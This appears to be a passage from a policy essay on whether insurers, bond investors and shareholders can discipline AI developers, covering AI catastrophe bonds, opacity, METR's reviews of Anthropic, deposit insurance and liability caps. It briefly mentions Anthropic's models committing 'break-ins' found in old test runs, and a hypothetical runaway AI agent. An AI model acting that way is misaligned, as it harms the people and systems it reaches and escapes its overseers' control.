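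Abraham and Schwarcz answered in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often don't do these things well. According to Trout's summary of the sceptics' evidence, some insurers underprice cover to win business, or encourage clients to tick boxes and hide information that could help someone sue them. Insurers also struggle to coordinate. If safety research costs $10 million and would save the industry $20 million in claims, an insurer with a fifth of the market would lose money by funding it alone, because its own claims would fall by only $4 million.

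Neither side denies that insurers sometimes reduce harm. They disagree about how often insurers' efforts outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates, an outcome Trout calls a net regulatory effect. So it matters a lot whether AI is more like the cases where insurers did well or the ones where they did badly.

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison in subject matter, and its record is mixed. Insurers first paid for hacking losses under policies not written with hacking in mind, then excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies. After ransomware claims rose around 2020, many insurers raised their prices and began to require basic defences such as multi-factor authentication. This is the kind of discipline hoped for with AI, but insurers imposed it only after the losses, and security staff had recommended the same precautions for years. Schwarcz and Wolff's 2025 paper uses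 cybersecurity to draw lessons about the limits of regulating AI safety through liability and insurance.

Cyber policies now also widely exclude state-sponsored attacks, following bulletins from Lloyd's in 2022 and 2024, according to Stewarts. These attacks are the part of cyber risk that most resembles an AI catastrophe.

Nuclear power is the best example for supporters of using insurance to make AI safer. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) sends specialist engineers to inspect nuclear plants regularly and shares their recommendations with the operators. Past claims are too rare to show which plants are dangerous, so insurers study how an accident could happen. ANI has a monopoly on third-party liability cover for American nuclear plants, so it gets the full benefit of its research and can't lose a client to a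 less demanding insurer.

The operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which does its own inspections. In one case INPO got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by telling the board and the federal regulator about warnings the managers had ignored. This is much clearer influence over managers than Bliss and Flannery found among bank investors.

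Insurance doesn't explain all of this. INPO is an industry body, and Trout attributes its success partly to peer pressure and the constant threat of government action. The federal Price-Anderson Act also shapes the arrangement. And a reactor is easier to inspect than an AI system, because engineers understand how it works and it changes little between inspections.

### Trout's conditions for AI

In his 2025 paper, Trout first asks where insurance could improve on the incentives that developers already have. He sees the most room for improvement in catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers, since customers already punish some faults in the products they use. He also points to overconfidence, a race for market share, and the risk that one company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation.

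Trout does not expect the insurance market to use that room successfully without help, so he proposes a law that would require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He wants the law to encourage them to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, and to forbid them from relying on pure captives. He thinks this would work best if the law made developers liable without proof of fault, or channelled all liability to them.

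A mutual insurer would give developers a reason to monitor each other. If five developers shared losses equally, each would pay a fifth of the cost of another's accident, so each would want to see the others' safeguards. The main difficulty is that developers guard their methods closely, and they would have to show them to competitors or to inspectors whom their competitors help to employ. Members might also agree on weak standards to save money.

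Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from greater interest in AI insurance, although he says it did not fund the research. His argument about what the present market lacks is persuasive. A premium can discipline a developer only if the insurer stands to bear a large loss and can inspect the developer. Today's small policies and broad exclusions give insurers little exposure to loss and little ability to inspect. Nuclear insurers have both, but their industry changes much more slowly than AI.

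### Catastrophe bonds for AI

If insurers don't have enough capital, developers might turn to the bond market. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a secure account, typically for three to five years, and receive interest. If a specified disaster happens, the money pays claims. Otherwise the investors get it back.

A recent academic proposal would apply this to AI. A developer would issue a bond, and if its AI system caused a specified harm, the investors' money would compensate the victims. The bond's yield would give a market price for the risk. If the safe rate is 4%, a yield of 7.2% on a one-year bond implies that investors see about a 3% chance of losing everything. Investors also want a reward for bearing risk, so their true estimate would be somewhat lower.

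The proposal models an AI system's impact as a number with an average μ and a spread s. The bond pays out if the impact falls below a threshold τ, and the probability q of that is

q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((μ − τ) ÷ s))

Safer systems have a higher μ. Disclosure reduces s because it makes investors less uncertain about what the system will do. If μ is 2 and τ is −4, reducing s from 1.5 to 1.2 lowers q from 1.8% to 0.7% and the yield from about 5.9% to 4.7%. The developer would therefore save money by disclosing more, as long as the disclosures didn't also lower investors' estimate of μ.

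Yields would be hard to compare because each developer would choose its own trigger for payment. One might promise to pay whenever its agents cause $100 million of damage to outsiders, and another only if a court finds it responsible for more than $10 billion. Investors might put the chances of payment at 3% and 0.2%, giving yields of 7.2% and 4.2%. The second developer would look safer even if the two were equally dangerous.

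Investors benefit from a trigger that is rarely met because they keep their money, and in the proposal's model a more extreme threshold lowers the yield. A developer would therefore pay investors less if it promised victims less. The proposal's supporters expect investors to demand higher yields for weak triggers, which may be true of vague ones because they could lead to disputes over payment. If an outside body set one trigger for all developers, none could lower its yield by choosing a weaker one, though supporters argue that any fixed list of harms would soon be out of date.

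If the bonds all had the same trigger, they could show whether investors think a pause makes a developer safer, which Anthropic's share price could not. The money would already be in the account, so a bond's value would depend much less than a share's on the developer's future sales. If the yield on the pausing developer's bond fell after the pause while yields on rivals' bonds did not, that would be fairly good evidence that investors thought the developer had become safer.

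The saving might reach the developer slowly, since only newly issued bonds would carry the lower interest rate. The bonds would also create moral hazard, because investors would pay for accidents that the developer might otherwise have to pay for itself. The proposal doesn't require developers to issue bonds, so one that expected to pay a high yield could stay out of the market.

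## How opacity weakens discipline

Investors, customers and insurers can reward a careful developer only if they can tell that it is careful. This is hard when the developer is opaque, meaning that outsiders cannot observe or verify how risky its activities are. When a developer announces a pause, outsiders may not know whether it stopped, what it would have done otherwise, or how dangerous its model is.

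### What a pause leaves hidden

Training happens in data centres that the public can't enter. METR's autumn review of Anthropic identified three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Nobody could have dated those training runs from the products Anthropic was selling. A developer could also announce a pause and secretly keep training, or resume early. This undermines the premise that outsiders can observe and check a pause.

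Even if outsiders could observe a pause, they would not know what the developer would otherwise have done. If an inspector had confirmed in December that Anthropic was not pretraining a new model, that would not show that the company had planned to start in November. If outsiders don't know the original date, a careless developer whose run is six weeks late because of faulty chips can say that it chose to wait. It gives up nothing by saying so, so the premise that a careless developer would not copy a careful one fails.

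The third gap is information about the size of the hazard. The earlier estimate that a pause might cut the premium on $300 million of cover by $3 million assumed that the pause halved a 2% chance of a full payout. If the chance was only 0.02%, halving it would cut the premium by $30,000. An insurer that can't tell which figure is closer has no basis for a discount, even though it would bear the loss. The premise that the audience will change its terms then fails.

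Electricity records could show that a training run had stopped, and old planning documents could show when it was due to start. But measuring how dangerous a model is requires testing it. When a developer delays pretraining, there is no model to test yet, so even the developer can only estimate how dangerous it would be.

### Whether banks are unusually opaque

Outsiders can't inspect a bank's loans one by one either. Economists have tested whether this makes banks harder to judge than other firms, and two well-known studies reached different conclusions.

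Morgan (2002), in *Rating Banks*, measured opacity by how often the rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's split, meaning that their grades for a bond differed by at least one notch. If a firm's risk is hard to see, two sets of experts should disagree about it more often. Morgan's working paper (2000) covers the first ratings of 7,862 bonds that American firms issued between January 1983 and July 1993.

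| Issuer | Bonds with split ratings | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 62.9% | 0.30 |
| Insurers | 81.3% | 0.09 |
| Public utilities | 50.1% | 0.45 |
| All issuers except banks | 50.0% | 0.45 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p − e) ÷ (100 − e)

Here p is the percentage of bonds the agencies agreed on, and e is the percentage they would have agreed on by chance. For banks, p was 37.1 and e was 10.6, which gives 0.30. Perfect agreement would give 1.

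Bank bonds were safer than average and had shorter maturities, which should have made them easier to rate. After adjusting for these differences and for the size and year of each issue, Morgan found that bank bonds were about 18 percentage points more likely to receive a split rating.

He then looked at what the banks owned, using about 530 bonds from 96 bank holding companies. The agencies disagreed more about banks with many loans or trading assets, and less about banks with more capital. Loans are hard for outsiders to value, and although trading assets are easy to value, a bank can change its positions in moments. AI developers pose both problems, because outsiders can't easily judge a model's behaviour and a developer can quickly switch its chips to a different use.

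*Asset Opaqueness and Split Bond Ratings* contrasts Morgan's view with an older explanation for splits, that the agencies make random errors and disagree about bonds near the border between two grades. Random errors alone don't readily explain why splits depended on what a bank owned. Gu (2011) also confirmed Morgan's main result with bonds issued between 1991 and 2010.

Flannery, Kwan and Nimalendran (2004), in *Market evidence on the opaqueness of banking firms' assets*, studied how bank shares trade. Their approach relies on dealers widening the gap between their buying and selling prices to cover the risk of losing money to better-informed traders. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110. If 10% of traders know which and the rest buy or sell at random, a dealer who just breaks even will buy at $99 and sell at $101. If 30% know, the prices become $97 and $103.

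Flannery and colleagues compared banks with non-financial firms of similar size and found that large banks listed on the New York Stock Exchange traded very much like those firms. Smaller banks on Nasdaq traded much less often than comparable firms, but with very similar spreads. The researchers also found no sign of unusual opacity in analysts' earnings forecasts, and concluded that bank assets were "simply boring".

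Flannery, Nimalendran and Kwan extended this work to September 2009 in *The 2007-09 Financial Crisis and Bank Opaqueness* (2010). They found that large banks had looked no more opaque than other firms until mid-2007, but that both large and small banks became sharply more opaque during the crisis.

Both studies could be right, because they measure different things. A bond rating concerns default, which is rare, while a share's daily trading depends largely on ordinary profits. Traders can understand a bank's earnings well and still have little idea how it would fare in a crisis.

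The same could easily be true of AI developers. Investors will see Anthropic's revenue every quarter, so its shares may trade with narrow spreads even if nobody outside the company understands the dangers of its models. The opacity might affect trading only after a serious accident, when investors want to know which other developers have the same fault.

Nobody can yet repeat Morgan's test on AI developers, because too few experts grade the same models on the same scale. But one assessment produced something like a split rating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

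### How investors read silence

Investors may draw conclusions when a developer publishes nothing about its risks. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if sellers can easily disclose information and buyers can check it, buyers will assume the worst of a seller who stays silent.

Suppose five developers are worth $100 billion, $90 billion, $80 billion, $70 billion and $60 billion, depending on how safe they are, and each can prove its value for free. If all five stay silent, investors will pay the average of $80 billion for each, so the two safest developers disclose their value. The other three are worth $70 billion on average, so the $80 billion developer discloses too. Investors would then pay $65 billion for either of the last two, so the $70 billion developer also discloses. Only the most dangerous developer stays silent, so investors can identify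 it.

Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI, nobody would need to force developers to disclose anything. But it depends on several conditions, most of which AI developers don't meet:

- Disclosure has to be cheap. If proof cost $12 billion, perhaps because it gave secrets to rivals, only the two safest developers would provide it. Investors would pay $70 billion for each of the others, including the one worth $80 billion.
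- Outsiders have to be able to check what a developer discloses. Liability for false statements to shareholders helps, but there is no accepted test that proves a model safe.
- The developer has to know its own risk, and investors have to know that it knows. Otherwise silence may only mean that it hasn't found out.
- Investors have to notice what is missing. They can't hold silence about a model against its developer if they don't know the model exists.
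- They have to agree on what counts as bad news. Someone worried about losing control of AI will be alarmed to hear that a company is improving its models faster, but a shareholder may be delighted.

Company filings give little sign of unravelling, in which companies disclose their risks because investors assume the worst of those that stay silent. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) collected 7,856 AI-related filings from November 2022 to September 2025 on Form 8-K, which American listed companies use to report significant events. The filings almost exclusively concerned commercial ventures. This doesn't prove that companies hid anything, since many may have had no serious AI failure to report. But unravelling would probably have led more of them to describe their risks and how they controlled them.

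### When looking for danger makes a developer look dangerous

Disclosure can favour a careless developer over a careful one. Suppose a careful developer's models have five serious faults and its tests find 80% of them, while a careless developer's models have ten and its tests find 20%. The careful developer reports four faults and the careless one reports two. An investor who compares only the number of reported faults will prefer the careless developer.

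The investor could correct for this by dividing each count by the share of faults the tests find (4 ÷ 0.8 = 5, and 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10). But a developer with poor tests probably doesn't know how many faults they miss.

A developer that expects investors to count faults in this way has a reason not to look for them. Anthropic learned of its own models' break-ins by reviewing old test runs, and it would have had less to announce if it hadn't looked. Publishing the number of runs helps, because investors can see how widely the company searched. Having an outside body give every developer's models the same tests would help more.

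### What METR's review let outsiders verify

The main remedies differ in what an investor or insurer could learn from them about a pause.

| Remedy | Did training stop? | When would it have started? | How dangerous is the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off review of internal data | Only while the review lasts | Yes, if reviewers see the plans | Partly |
| Evaluators who stay inside the company | Yes, if their remit covers training | Yes, if they see the plans | Partly |
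| Incident reports | No | No | Only after something goes wrong |
| Audits under state law | Only if the law covers it | Only if the law covers it | Partly, if the audit includes tests |
| Securities filings | The company's word, with legal liability | Only if the company gives a date | Mainly where investors could lose money |

The best example of a one-off review is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

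METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's main capability index had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, though other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The private data allowed METR to correct what Anthropic had told the public. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic considered it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. A shareholder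 with only the public documents would have struggled to find either problem.

Readers of METR's report can't check most of its reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers can therefore learn a lot from the report if they trust METR's conclusions, but little otherwise.

The redactions have a reasonable safety justification. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drove the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. But the same justification would cover almost anything a company wanted to hide for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell the safety motive from the commercial one.

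The review also shows how openness can backfire. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* is a typical headline. If OpenAI or Google was accelerating just as quickly, Anthropic looked worse than its rivals partly because it had given METR access. Investors don't seem to have minded, given strong demand for Anthropic's shares two weeks later.

METR had set out to measure the speed of progress, and its access ended on 29 October, before the delayed training run was due to begin. It was therefore in a poor position to confirm that the run had stopped.

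### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who stay at a company could do better. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its own employees'. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits.

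Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval before publishing.

If a developer gave its evaluators a dated training schedule before deciding on any delay, they could easily confirm how far a later pause had moved the start of training, without publishing the schedule. They would also need to check that the developer had reserved the chips and assigned the staff, because otherwise it could fill the schedule with dates it never meant to keep.

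The main objection to outside evaluation is that the evaluators may not be independent. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though it accepts free use of developers' models. It also depends on developers for access, so it has a reason to avoid offending them. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and both companies choose their own reviewers.

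The METR team's small size is another problem. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Bank examiners also have legal powers, while METR has access only because Anthropic allows it.

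The expense is a weaker objection. METR's autumn review took about 27 person-weeks. Even at $500,000 a year for each person, that would come to roughly $260,000, plus the time of Anthropic's staff, which is far less than the cost of delaying a model. Finding enough qualified and independent reviewers may be much harder than paying them.

Private evaluation may also make outsiders less certain. Tiwari studied American banks with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets that had to run stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a crisis. The banks became more opaque while they didn't have to publish the results. The comparison fits evaluators who need the company's permission to publish better than it fits METR, which does publish its conclusions.

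An insurer could get around some of this secrecy by signing a confidentiality agreement and reading the unredacted findings before setting a premium. Shareholders are less able to do this, because a listed company generally can't give selected investors important information it keeps from everyone else.

### Reports to governments and shareholders

Incident reports would give insurers the record of past AI losses they lack. The reports would be most useful if every developer had to report the same kinds of events, including near misses. But they can't confirm that a developer has paused, and they reveal a danger only after it has led to an incident or near miss.

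The benefit to outsiders also depends on who can read the reports. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. As enacted, the law exempts those reports from public-records requests, so an investor would see at most an anonymised yearly summary. The law also requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require an audit.

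A state that required audits could apply one standard to every developer, and none could refuse. This would reduce the penalty developers face for looking harder for problems in their own systems. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety policy will give a good report to a company that follows a weak one.

Strauss and colleagues want the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to require more disclosure about AI. The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which they use as a model, requires listed companies to report a material incident within four business days. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. They propose a similar item for AI incidents on Form 8-K and a permanent section on AI risks and governance in annual reports. They also want the SEC to explain which AI risks are material and to prosecute companies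 that make false claims about AI.

*AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) lists major changes to safety guardrails among the events a company should report. Under such a rule, a company might have to report a safety pause in a formal filing. As with Anthropic's prospectus, the legal risk of lying would make the account more believable, though nobody would have inspected the training run.

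The proposal deliberately concentrates on commercial risk. Strauss and O'Reilly argue that the risks companies need to disclose come from market competition rather than rogue models. A company would therefore have to report a danger to third parties only if it could also affect investors, for example through lawsuits or lost sales. This leaves out much of the harm that a pause is supposed to prevent.

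The rules would also need to cover private companies. Before 2012, a company with 500 shareholders of record generally had to register with the SEC and publish regular reports. Congress raised the threshold to 2,000, or 500 who don't count as wealthy or professional investors, and stopped counting employees paid in shares. An investment vehicle that pools money from many people can also count as a single shareholder. Strauss and colleagues want to reverse these changes, which they say helped OpenAI and Anthropic stay private. Anthropic has since listed its shares, but OpenAI has not. If the SEC required companies that report to it to disclose AI incidents but left the thresholds alone, Anthropic would have to disclose its incidents and OpenAI would not, so investors might conclude that Anthropic was more dangerous.

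## How guarantees and limited liability weaken discipline

Investors have little reason to demand compensation for losses that someone else would bear, even if they know exactly how dangerous a developer is. A guarantee shifts losses to whoever gives it, usually the state. Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, leaves part of the loss with the victims.

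### What deposit insurance did to interest rates

In *Market discipline and deposit insurance*, Demirgüç-Kunt and Huizinga (2004) found that explicit deposit insurance lets banks pay depositors less interest but weakens market discipline. Their working paper, *Market Discipline and Financial Safety Net Design* (1999), used data on about 2,500 banks from 1990 to 1997.

They first looked at 38 countries separately, comparing each bank's interest costs with its equity, profits and liquid assets the year before. In 30 of the countries, safer banks tended to pay less interest. They found no evidence of this in Norway, Nigeria or Pakistan, where depositors had got all their money back after banking crises.

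They then compared 28 countries with each other, some with explicit deposit insurance and some without. In simplified form, they estimated

interest cost = α + β·S + δ·D + φ·(D × S) + other influences

S measures the bank's safety, and D is 1 if the country has explicit deposit insurance and 0 if it doesn't. If β is negative, safer banks pay less. If φ is positive, insurance reduces that reward for safety.

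Insurance lowered the average interest rate banks paid on deposits by 0.46 or 0.67 percentage points, depending on the method. A bank with $1 billion of deposits would save $4.6 million or $6.7 million a year. Insurance also made interest rates less sensitive to a bank's liquid assets, although some sensitivity remained. The results for equity were less consistent, and one method suggested that insurance made rates more sensitive to equity.

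The comparison may understate the effect of guarantees, because governments without a formal scheme often rescue depositors anyway. Depositors can also doubt a formal guarantee. Demirgüç-Kunt and Huizinga cite research finding that in 1987, when the fund that insured American savings and loans was insolvent, riskier institutions had to pay more interest even on fully insured deposits.

### The largest American banks

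Bondholders have no deposit insurance, but they may expect the government to rescue a bank whose failure would damage the economy. When this belief is widespread but nobody has legally promised a rescue, it is called an implicit guarantee. Flannery and Sorescu found that bondholders began to price risk once they expected to bear losses, which suggests that an implicit guarantee can weaken market discipline considerably.

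Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2016), in *The End of Market Discipline?*, looked for implicit guarantees in American bonds traded between 1990 and 2012. They used about 45,000 observations from more than 300 financial firms and 75,000 from about 1,000 other companies. Their main measure of safety was distance to default, roughly how far a firm's assets exceed its debts, relative to how much the value of those assets fluctuates.

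The table shows how much a bond's spread over government debt fell when this measure improved by one standard deviation.

| Type of firm | Medium-sized firms | Largest tenth of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 1.05 points | 0.21 points |
| Non-financial | 0.56 points | 0.49 points |

The reward for becoming safer was 80% smaller for the largest financial firms than for medium-sized ones. Among nonfinancial companies, the difference was only about 12%, so the general advantages of size don't explain the gap among financial firms.

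After the government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail in the 2008 crisis, spreads rose more at large financial firms than at small ones and became more sensitive to risk. The opposite happened after the rescue of Bear Stearns and the government's wider support programmes. Investors seem to have been pricing the chance of a government rescue as well as the firms' own risk.

The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act was meant to end expectations of bailouts, partly by giving regulators a way to impose losses on a large bank's creditors while its businesses kept running. Acharya and colleagues at first found that the law had changed little, but when Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2022) extended the study to 2020, they found no significant difference between large and small financial firms after 2012. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, also found that investors thought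 bailouts less likely than before the crisis. After adjusting for insolvency risk, the largest American banks were paying roughly 170% more for wholesale debt.

Governments can both weaken and revive implicit guarantees. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it was only about the sixteenth-largest American lender, yet the authorities protected all its depositors. The start-ups that had rushed to withdraw uninsured money would have got it back anyway. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt (2024), in *Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline*, argue that this protection strengthened expectations of future support.

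### The case for guarantees

Guarantees also prevent panics. Economists usually explain this with Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's 1983 model, in which a run can destroy a sound bank.

Suppose 100 people each deposit $1 in a bank, which invests the money in projects that will be worth $120 in a year but would sell for only $80 today. If ten people need their money now, the bank can sell an eighth of the projects and pay them. The rest will be worth $105 next year, enough to pay each of the other 90 people about $1.17. But if everyone asks for their money today, the bank can pay only the first 80 people. Anyone who expects a run therefore has reason to join it, even if they believe the projects are good.

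In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a credible guarantee removes depositors' reason to rush to withdraw. The guarantee costs nothing, because the run it protects against never happens. But the model assumes that the bank's investments are riskless. In later models where banks choose how risky their investments are, guarantees still prevent runs, but they also give depositors less reason to monitor banks and banks more reason to take risks.

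When Denmark limited its deposit insurance, deposits above the new limit fell by half. After Bolivia introduced deposit insurance, banks made riskier loans without paying higher rates for their own funding. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt consider the evidence on bank risk mixed and think much depends on how a country designs its insurance scheme.

The argument for guarantees is weaker for AI developers than for banks, because AI developers don't have depositors who can all withdraw at once. The nearest equivalent to a bank run would be lenders refusing to renew loans for a developer's half-built data centres. A guarantee could prevent such a panic, but it would also give lenders less reason to care whether the developer was taking sensible risks.

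### The part of the loss that shareholders don't bear

Limited liability weakens discipline even without a government guarantee. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. But shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. Even if investors know all these figures, the share price will reflect only 15% of the expected harm.

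If H is the harm, W the value of the company and p the probability of the accident, then

expected harm = p × H

shareholders' expected loss = p × (the smaller of H and W)

| Harm if the accident happens | Expected harm | Shareholders' expected loss | Part reflected in the share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1tn | $10bn | $10bn | 100% |
| $3tn | $30bn | $15bn | 50% |
| $10tn | $100bn | $15bn | 15% |
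| $100tn | $1tn | $15bn | 1.5% |

Lawyers and economists call such a company judgment-proof because it couldn't pay the full damages it might cause. It therefore has no financial reason to worry about the part it couldn't pay. The problem is worst for the largest accidents and exists only when victims can sue successfully, because if they can't, even the 15% is too high.

Suppose the developer could halve the chance of the $10 trillion accident by spending $20 billion. This would reduce the expected harm by $50 billion, so it would be worth doing. But it would reduce shareholders' expected losses by only $7.5 billion, so they would prefer the company not to spend the money.

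A precaution that limits the damage can be worth even less to shareholders. If better monitoring would stop a runaway AI agent sooner and reduce the harm from $10 trillion to $5 trillion, shareholders would gain nothing, because the company would go bankrupt either way.

This also limits how much a pause can raise a share price. A pause that halved the 1% risk would add about 0.5% to the value of this company, before subtracting lost sales. Anthropic's shares moved by much more than that on days with no safety announcement.

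### Investors who own everything

One reply is that large investors own shares in thousands of companies, so they would bear much of the harm that the developer couldn't pay for. A pension fund might lose its stake in the developer and also lose money on its shares in banks, airlines and power companies.

Suppose $4 trillion of the $10 trillion of harm falls on other listed companies, and the developer's $1.5 trillion goes to victims in proportion to their losses. The listed companies would receive $0.6 trillion. Investors who own the whole stock market would lose $1.5 trillion on the developer and a net $3.4 trillion on the other companies, so they would bear 49% of the harm instead of 15%.

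This gives diversified investors a good reason to care about the risk, but it doesn't make the developer's share price reflect the extra 34%. A fund that sells its shares in the developer still owns the airlines and banks. To reduce its risk, it has to change what the developer does by voting or persuading managers. Anthropic's outside shareholders can't outvote its founders, and any fund that spends money on persuasion shares the benefit with every other investor. Diversified investors also expect AI to make their other companies more profitable, so they may not want the developer to slow down.

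Diversification doesn't help with a catastrophe after which nobody can pay or collect a claim. Human extinction is the extreme case, and its probability doesn't affect relative share prices, as explained earlier. A lesser disaster could have a similar effect if it destroyed the courts, or bankrupted the insurers and the companies that owed money. Judging a developer by what its shareholders stand to lose would then give the least weight to the worst accidents.

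### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power raised the same difficulty in the 1950s. Private insurers couldn't cover the worst possible accident, and companies were reluctant to build reactors that might bankrupt them. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which combined compulsory insurance with a limit on liability.

The Act now provides two layers of cover for large commercial reactors.

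1. The operator buys about $500 million of private liability insurance for each site.

2. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, paying no more than about $25 million per reactor a year.

With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers total roughly $16 billion, which is also the limit on liability. If the damage is greater, Congress has committed to considering what further compensation is necessary, possibly from taxpayers' money, but it has not promised a particular sum.

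The second layer was originally a government indemnity of $500 million. From 1975, Congress replaced it with shared contributions from the operators, which gave each operator a direct financial interest in the safety of the others.

Critics call the Act a subsidy because operators don't pay for the risk above the limit. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 shows how far damage could exceed that limit. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the disaster's cost at about ¥21.5 trillion. Excluding roughly ¥8 trillion for decommissioning the plant, the cost was about ¥13.5 trillion ($120 billion), more than seven times the American limit.

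The size of the subsidy depends mainly on how likely such an accident is. With a limit of $16 billion, a $120 billion accident would leave $104 billion uncovered. If the chance is one in a million per reactor each year, the uncovered risk is worth about $104,000 a year per reactor. If it is one in 10,000, it is worth $10.4 million. The Congressional Budget Office concluded in 2008 that the subsidy was probably less than 1% of the cost of power from a new reactor, but the reliability of such an estimate depends on the accuracy of the accident probability it assumes.

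Defenders of liability caps reply that bankruptcy would limit the operator's liability anyway. Trout makes the same argument for AI: a cap well above what a developer could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, would give victims more compensation than liability that is unlimited only on paper. He also argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. An insurance premium would make them pay something now for a loss they don't expect.

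Both sides have a point, because the Act can increase what victims recover while reducing what shareholders lose. If a utility worth $10 billion owned one reactor and caused $50 billion of harm to others, victims could recover up to $10 billion plus any insurance without the Act, and the utility's shareholders would lose everything. With the Act, victims would have about $16 billion available, but the utility would pay only about $166 million beyond its insurance. Its shareholders would still lose the reactor, so they would have a strong reason to avoid accidents, but they would bear less of the cost of harm to others.

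An AI developer might not lose anything equivalent to the reactor, since a model that has caused a disaster can still exist and be valuable, so the level of the cap would matter more. Trout suggested in 2024 that a cap much above $200 billion would probably lead developers to do less rather than take more care. No independent developer was worth that much at the time. For today's largest developers, a $200 billion cap could be less than they are able to pay. In the example above, it would reduce the share of the $10 trillion harm that the developer pays for from 15% to 2%. Trout's argument therefore now requires a much higher cap.

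### What resembles a guarantee for AI

AI developers have no equivalent of deposit insurance or the Price-Anderson Act. But several arrangements could lead investors or customers to expect someone else to bear a loss.

| Arrangement | Legal promise or expectation? | Who might feel protected? |
|---|---|---|
| A federal rescue of a developer | Expectation, which officials have denied | Lenders and perhaps shareholders |
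| A government contract | Legal promise to pay for work, not to prevent failure | Lenders and shareholders |
| Strategic importance to the state | Expectation | Lenders and shareholders |
| A large partner's stake | Expectation of further support | Lenders and smaller shareholders |
| An indemnity for customers | Legal promise by the developer | Customers |

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the federal government could provide a "backstop", or guarantee, that would make it cheaper to borrow for computing infrastructure. OpenAI planned to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years. Friar soon clarified that the company was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments.

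The next day David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the United States had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed. Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. In an interview published around the same time, he had said he expected the government to end up as AI's insurer of last resort.

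These denials probably reduced expectations of a rescue, but investors have reason to doubt that officials would keep to them in a crisis. Acharya and colleagues point out that American authorities have long avoided saying which banks they would save. In 2008 the authorities let Lehman fail but rescued the insurer AIG. Sacks's argument is fairly strong when one developer fails because of its own mistakes, but weaker if a collapse in financing threatens several at once, because there may then be no healthy rival to replace them.

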